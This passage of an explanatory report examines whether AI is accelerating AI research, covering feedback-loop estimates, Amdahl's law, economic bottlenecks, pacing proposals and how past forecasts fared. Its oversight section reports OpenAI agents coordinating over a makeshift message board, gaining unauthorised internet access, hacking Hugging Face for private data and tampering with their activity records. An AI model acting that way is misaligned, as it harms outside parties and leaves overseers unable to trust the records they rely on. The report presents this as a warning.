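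A company's wording can also affect how readers understand its findings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

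Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the doubling is measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

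Crossing it doesn't mean that an intelligence explosion has begun, because progress could stay at twice its old pace without accelerating further.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. This requires:

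r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

They set r at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources that companies put into research had both been roughly tripling each year. For the last term, they compared models' scores on the Epoch index with the computing power used to train them. Multiplying the computing power by about 2.7 raises the score by 6.5 points, and they assumed that an equivalent improvement in algorithms does the same. For the product to be above 1, the middle term has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

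To estimate the actual gain, they used the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025, when studies could not show that AI clearly helped engineers, and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a total gain of about ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and small changes to its inputs can reverse the result. They cite three estimates of how fast AI software is improving, the highest of which is tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows the result if that estimate is right, or if one of two other inputs is wrong.

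| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 percent | 9 percent |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| Research resources grow ninefold a year | 31 percent | 9 percent |
| AI makes staff 2 times as productive, not 4 times | 15 percent | 4 percent |

If algorithms improved tenfold, the acceleration would already sustain itself. Faster growth in research resources would make that less likely, because companies would have needed more effort for the same improvement. Such growth is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If resources and algorithms both improved faster than assumed, the errors in the two assumptions could cancel out.

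The 9 percent average is probably too high, because staff may overestimate their gains and their labour is only one part of research effort. But it is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has recently been worth more. A model that can run an experiment overnight saves a researcher much more time than one that can only suggest a line of code. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that gains have not reached the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it.

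This estimate is compatible with METR's because a loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Multiplying the 9 percent by 6.5 gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6. If every gain leads to another gain 0.56 times as large, the total is 1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + 0.18 + …, or about 2.3, so the pace of progress could more than double and then stop increasing. At a strength of 0.9 the total would be 10, and at 1 it would have no limit, so a modest further increase in what each point is worth could matter a great deal.

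### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from the broad capabilities that make it useful across the economy. Because the loop needs only the narrow ones, AI could improve ever faster at coding, mathematics and other tasks with answers that a computer can quickly check, but slowly at work where success is hard to define.

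The loop could also slow because AI runs out of things it can improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still use half as much computing power as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that already uses chips at 50 percent of their capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve whatever is holding it back.

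The mixed results on debugging are consistent with this. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But at Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find the single obscure setting behind a fault that had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. The company says this would normally take two or three days. Claude could change one setting at a time and see whether the crash went away. When an experiment runs normally but gives a misleading result, there is no crash to alert the researcher.

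Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index. Epoch's work is largely research and analysis about AI, so an index score is an unreliable guide to how well a model does research, even research close to its makers' own field.

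## Whether laboratories, factories and people could keep up

New medicines and batteries need trials and factories as well as ideas, so most technology could keep advancing at close to its old pace even during a very fast intelligence explosion. If it did speed up, people would have to follow and steer discoveries arriving many times faster than they do now.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. The other parts take as long as before and soon account for most of the running time. Engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law, and it applies to any project whose steps have to follow one another:

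speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes into the steps that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those steps run. If 80 percent of a project runs 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008, or 0.208, of its former time, so it runs about 4.8 times faster.

| Share of the project that runs 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole | Share of the new total spent on the slow steps |
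|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 99 percent |
| 80 percent | 4.8 times | 96 percent |
| 95 percent | 17 times | 84 percent |
| 99 percent | 50 times | 50 percent |

Suppose a new drug takes four years to find and test in the laboratory, and another six to test in patients. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, the drug still takes just over six years.

A slow step delays every project, but it limits how many projects finish each year only if nobody can expand its capacity. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs and hospitals could test them all at once, ten times as many would reach patients each year after an initial wait of about six years. But drug trials need volunteers, clinics and staff, which are hard to multiply by ten. The law also assumes that the slow steps stay as slow as they were, and AI might shorten some of them.

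### Weak links in the economy

Economists make a similar argument. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, who helped measure the falling output of chip researchers, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation on a table of numbers. Computers do it very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

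In models of this kind, an unlimited supply of one product raises total output by only about that product's share of the economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Amdahl's law gives the same answer when p is 2 percent and s has no limit. Human-level AI would affect much more than the software industry. By the same formula, if it supplied unlimited amounts of the work behind a third of the economy, the country would be 50 percent richer, and at nine-tenths it would be ten times as rich. Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

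Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) examines how much automation has contributed to American growth. Automation accounts for about half of that growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. When companies automate a task, they move it from people, who get better at it slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. Over thirty years, a 3-point difference makes the task about 2.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been.

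Jones and Tonetti then used their model to simulate the future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output is 4 percent higher by 2040 in the simulation, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones reaches these modest figures even though he thinks AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", as he writes in a journal article that *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises.

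In Jones's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13 percent a year by 2040, a rate that doubles output in less than six years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, argues that even this is too slow. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, enough to double output in under three years, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for.

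The disagreement is mainly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks. Past automation took decades, which supports Jones and Tonetti, but no earlier machine could learn new kinds of intellectual work as today's AI systems do. But most evidence that AI saves money comes from tasks that are relatively easy for it, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* points out. The remaining tasks may therefore take longer to automate than recent experience suggests.

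### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. The number of human researchers grows by a few percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort available from AI has been growing more than 500 times as fast, so it would far exceed the human contribution soon after matching it.

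A rough calculation shows why they consider a tenfold speed-up possible even though ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, it grows about 50-fold in a century. To grow as much in ten years, it would have to increase by about 48 percent a year, and OpenAI's spending on computing power recently grew several times faster than that. But the calculation leaves out everything progress needs besides research effort, and Amdahl's law implies that any step that doesn't speed up will limit the overall gain.

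MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by squeezing the last hundred years into ten. At that pace, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would take less than four months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would take 31 hours. The faster pace would make little difference if people could also think and negotiate ten times faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which inventions arrive faster while parliaments, courts and voters need as long as ever to respond.

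### Why new technology spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, expect a much slower transition. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took about forty years. Where mistakes can kill people, AI methods come into use decades after they are invented.

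After a year and a half of rapid progress, the pair restated the position with a colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace for society. But they criticise people who point to a bottleneck without asking how it could be eased. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, computer simulations might replace some of the testing, or regulators might work differently.

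That amendment is sensible, but it makes the forecast less definite. If reform can remove bottlenecks, how long they last depends on politics. Governments sometimes act quickly, as when regulators approved the first Covid vaccines within a year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a position between these views in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

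- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster because a clever experimenter is waiting.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complicated or chaotic to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and fear of harm.
- The laws of physics rule some things out altogether.

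Amodei expected these limits to matter most at first, and expected AI to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by designing experiments on cells in a dish to answer questions that scientists used to study in animals. Allowing for this, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speed-up, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, even though AI systems might think a hundred times faster than people.

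The essay also argued that trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. Statistics support this, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. More effective drugs could therefore have smaller trials, but doctors would still have to wait ten years to learn whether a drug causes harm after ten years.

The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. Medicine could still have to wait for trials after an explosion in AI research, and AI could do great damage without such an explosion. Jones points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but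 speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal hack the financial system.

### What has sped up by late 2026

The best evidence about scientists comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. A scientist who works 45 hours a week and spends the saved time on more of the same work would get about 18 percent more done. That would be useful, but it is far from a century of progress in a decade. The estimate may also be wrong, because Google sells AI and METR's trial with programmers found that people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

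About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 percent who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Even a small mismatch adds up, so a laboratory that produces eleven hypotheses a month and tests ten will have sixty waiting after five years.

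Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that people and AI systems had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by the middle of that month, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent, so defenders have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with.

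Some companies have sped up their repairs. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before, according to Krebs on Security (October 2026). Others are far behind. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total. Anthropic had reported the other 4,866 to the software's maintainers, but they were not marked as fixed. The list may lag behind the actual repairs, but the gap is very large.

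Chan and colleagues suggest that in largely digital fields such as computer security, threats and defences could both move at the speed of AI. The backlog shows that defences don't automatically move that fast. A software flaw is entirely digital, but somebody still has to confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Chan and colleagues expect the gap between threats and defences to be worse in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject each person.

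Any acceleration is hard to see in the economy as a whole. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, above the 1.6 percent a year that Gordon found for 1970 to 2014 but below the 2.8 percent of the half-century before. Total output grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI, according to Axios (November 2026). Building a data centre adds to output immediately, but it raises productivity elsewhere only if other businesses learn to use the AI that runs there.

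These figures fit the slow-diffusion view better than MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade, but they are weak evidence against a later acceleration. That forecast concerns AI that can replace researchers, which companies did not yet have. Productivity statistics from electricity's first decades would also have shown little sign of its importance.

### People as a brake and as a safeguard

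A step that needs a person slows a project down, but it also gives somebody a chance to notice a mistake or refuse to go on. Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's measurements of automated research, calls the human bottleneck a good thing and essential for staying in control. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would do the necessary work between those tasks, which is hard to describe formally. They would not have to approve every step, provided they could see what was happening and intervene at enough points in the process.

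Narayanan's example is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still employ engineers. They release software somewhat faster, and it is unclear how much their customers have gained. He therefore expects no sudden change even if AI takes over every separate task in most office jobs. He makes an exception for AI research that runs in a closed loop without people, where he thinks human control could break down.

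Competition could lead companies to remove human steps even where they are useful, such as checking AI's work, and Amdahl's law shows how strong the pressure might become as AI gets faster. Suppose human review takes up 5 percent of a project's time. Without AI, dropping it would save only that 5 percent, which would hardly be worth the risk. Once AI does the rest 100 times faster, review takes up 84 percent of the remaining time, and a company that drops it can finish more than six times as fast.

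Chan and colleagues argue that people who do less research also lose the expertise to find and fix problems. The Anthropic employee who had not written code for about five months may still be able to judge Claude's code, but engineers who have never written much code may find it harder. AI could check other AI, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and recent systems have become harder to oversee.

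They give the example of OpenAI, which set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on computer security tests. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got access to the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Tampering with records is especially worrying because people who can't follow the work as it happens rely on those records afterwards.

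People could also lose political influence. Governments and companies need soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse orders. If AI did their work, a small group would need far fewer people's consent to seize or keep power. Chan and colleagues add that a country might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to attack first.

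None of this is certain. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave more time to respond. They also acknowledge that experiments, specialised materials and regulation could hold technology back even after that. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish work that AI could do from work that companies actually hand over to it, since law or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. The safeguard would then last as long as society accepted slower progress.

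### Whether mathematicians can keep up with the proofs

Mathematics offers an early test of whether experts can absorb what AI discovers. In about eight weeks from early October 2026, AI systems solved, or helped people solve, at least six famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. AI was fast on hard problems too. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. That problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award.

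Checking such proofs no longer takes long. When Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians needed about three years to work through it and publish full accounts. Now an AI system can also write its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean can verify every step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. OpenAI released a Lean version with its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a hard problem.

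Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it, but experts have begun to understand some of the new ones. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, identified a completely new construction in the proof. A specialist could therefore recognise what was new in it within weeks. Some of the proofs are also short. Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, is five pages long, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026).

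So far experts have kept up with the results, but conditions have been favourable. The problems were famous, so the best specialists dropped other work to read the solutions, and most of the problems were in different fields. If one field received a proof of this kind every week, its specialists might trust the computer on most of them instead of checking the proofs themselves. Mathematicians have faced something similar since 1976, when a proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check far more cases than anyone would work through by hand. They know that four colours are enough for any flat map, but many still find the proof unsatisfying because it gives so little sense of why.

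Most other fields have nothing like Lean. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work. In their own test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, but they had to read the papers first. A flood of plausible but poor research could therefore overwhelm experts sooner than a flood of good research, because they would spend their time sorting it.

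Patel goes further. He argues that AI research will see the same sudden leap because it is much like mathematics, in that AI can test its ideas and practise thousands of times. If he is right, an AI company's engineers would be in the mathematicians' position, but with less time to study each result before AI built on it. A mathematician can safely take a year to understand a proof, but a company that uses a new training method before understanding it may not discover a fault until the next system already has it.

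### Slowing AI down on purpose

If people can't speed up enough, governments and companies could slow AI down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

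By September Amodei (2026) wanted to go further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a law: companies would assess the risks of each new model, outsiders would test it, independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories, a speed limit would prevent fully automated self-improvement, and the government would help set the pace of the whole field.

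Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to help build later ones. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. If every round doubled capability, the four to six rounds possible in a year would still raise it 16- to 64-fold. The rule also covers only significantly better models, so a company might get around it by making many small improvements.

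The AI Futures Project tried to work out how much time Amodei's measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results from the group's model, which are highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
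| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

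Lifland supports a waiting period but thinks Amodei's is too short. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe may take many years, while the American lead over China is much shorter. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first and people would have to wait for its benefits. Vinge made the same argument about competition in 1993. That argument is strong against one country stopping alone but weaker against an agreement that both sides can check, which is why the July letter's request for better tools matters.

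OpenAI proposes limiting how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it advances. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Such a limit would address the dilemma more directly than a delay, since people might never catch up with a system far beyond them, however long they had. But regulators would need a reliable way to measure AI's abilities against people's, and the best index of AI progress is still a poor guide to how well a model does real work.

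Other critics distrust the people making the proposals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit large companies because small competitors can't afford to follow them. Safety advocates reply, according to VandeHei and Allen, that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

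Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Anthropic's wider strategy of staying near the front so that its safety practices pressure competitors to match them. He thinks this encourages competitors to race too, towards a safety standard that is still far too low. But he supports Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

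A rule that helps Anthropic's business could still make AI safer. The slow pace of lawmaking is a more serious problem than the company's motives. The leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Amodei now proposes a waiting period of about the same length.

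## How earlier forecasts have fared

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Twentieth-century believers in human-level AI mostly expected too much too soon. In 2025 and 2026, by contrast, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Dates for machine intelligence

Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000, and he was far off. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation. Good had based his forecast on little more than a guess about costs.

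In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the work of the retina, one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and scaled the answer up to the whole brain. He got 10 trillion operations a second. From the trend in computer prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both happened early. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could match it. In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion operations a second and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. A $2,000 graphics card reached that speed in 2025.

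These hardware forecasts were very accurate, but Virginia Tech's machine was no more intelligent than other computers of its day. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed was right, the machine matched it but still lacked the software for human-level intelligence. Moravec expected robots as intelligent as people by about 2040, so that forecast can't be judged yet.

Vinge also relied on the hardware trend. He gave dates, 2005 to 2030, instead of "the next thirty years" because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. No superhuman intelligence had appeared by 2023, thirty years after the essay, but the window has four years left. The hardware argument was less certain than the dates suggest. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's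 power, while another thought they might be ten billion times too weak.

Vinge described a levelling-off in computer hardware as a sign of a failed singularity. This has not appeared, because total computing power kept growing after clock speeds stalled.

Kurzweil's forecasts can't be judged yet either. He expects human-level AI by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who held five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. Even a machine that passed them might not be able to do most people's jobs.

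The 2045 date for the singularity comes from extending the trend in computing prices until the machines built in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. The forecast is about the amount of hardware and doesn't depend on any model of AI improving itself.

Kurzweil's shorter-term predictions have a mixed record. He judged that 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 were correct or nearly so, but volunteers who graded them for the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong rated only a little over 40 percent true or mostly true. For his 2019 predictions, the volunteers' figure was about a quarter. In many of the failures, Kurzweil had predicted that people would adopt some technology by a certain date, which suggests he underestimates how long new inventions take to spread.

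### Ninety-five predictions compared

Famous forecasts may not be typical, so for their paper "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To", Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were spread over many decades, but more than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, which is near enough to be exciting but too distant to be checked soon.

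Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes, so that they can hope to benefit. The data didn't support it.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, found that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet column. They had taken the column to show who was an expert, but it showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority. They agreed that this was an error. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column, and it remains a good reason to distrust a date given without an argument.

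### What the doubters predicted

Forecasts of stagnation have also failed. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress in the arts and sciences was nearly over. Within four years, molecular biologists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Vinge notes that Stent did allow one exception, accepting that the development of greater-than-human intelligence would break his projections.

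Huebner dated the peak of innovation to 1873 and extrapolated the decline to predict that by 2024 there would be as few innovations per person as in the Dark Ages. The years just before 2024 brought mRNA vaccines, the first approved gene-editing treatment and ChatGPT. This doesn't strictly refute Huebner, whose measure counts only the innovations on one list, but few people would say his prediction describes the world today. The slowdowns Modis predicted in chips and economic growth have not arrived on time either.

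The doubters have been more accurate about the economy. Gordon forecast in 2016 that American output per hour would grow by only about 1.2 percent a year until 2040. Growth has been somewhat faster so far, but it has not accelerated nearly as much as believers expect.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is the best-known doubter to have changed sides. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that only a program with general intelligence would be able to beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. For decades afterwards Hofstadter still thought human-level AI was very far away. In a 2023 interview, after half a century of studying the question, he said that language models had overturned some of his deepest beliefs and that AI might soon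 leave people far behind. His change of mind is stronger evidence of how surprising language models were than of how fast they will improve.

The doubters' clearest recent failure was in mathematics. When Grace's group surveyed over a thousand AI researchers in December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and that autumn Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who had expected anything like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

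Forecasts from 2025 were also far too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), 339 experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

### Eighteen months of recent forecasts

In March 2025 Todd, a writer on AI, argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. In October 2026 he reviewed how he and other forecasters had done. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. He found that AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

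| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent (Todd, higher than most) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | about 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

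Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. If AI improves steadily, a rise from 2 to 4 percent may be as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so a forecast that adds 2 points a year will soon be much too low.

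Other data support Todd's conclusion that experts underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

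But the ranking of the groups depends on the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037. Todd thinks AI is on track to complete six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, so even the 2028 forecast may be too late.

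Some forecasters also expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey designed partly to follow people who expect AI to automate AI research soon. The forecasters expected a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs real software, but the best system scored 81 percent. They were about right on tests of AI research skills, and they underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half.

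Company leaders look much worse if a forecast has to come true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions, of which five had reached a verdict by September. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were:

- Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years
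- Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in 2025
- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Todd's verdict is kinder because he allows for delay. He suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen. This works well for Amodei's claim about code. In March 2025 he gave it three to six months, and by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 percent of the new code at Anthropic, though probably much less elsewhere. Hinton's claim about radiologists doesn't fit even with the extra time, since they are still in short supply. The Ledger covers the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and its five verdicts are too few to give a reliable success rate.

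Amodei's most important forecast is still open, with one year left. At Davos in January 2025, he said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

### Grading "AI 2027"

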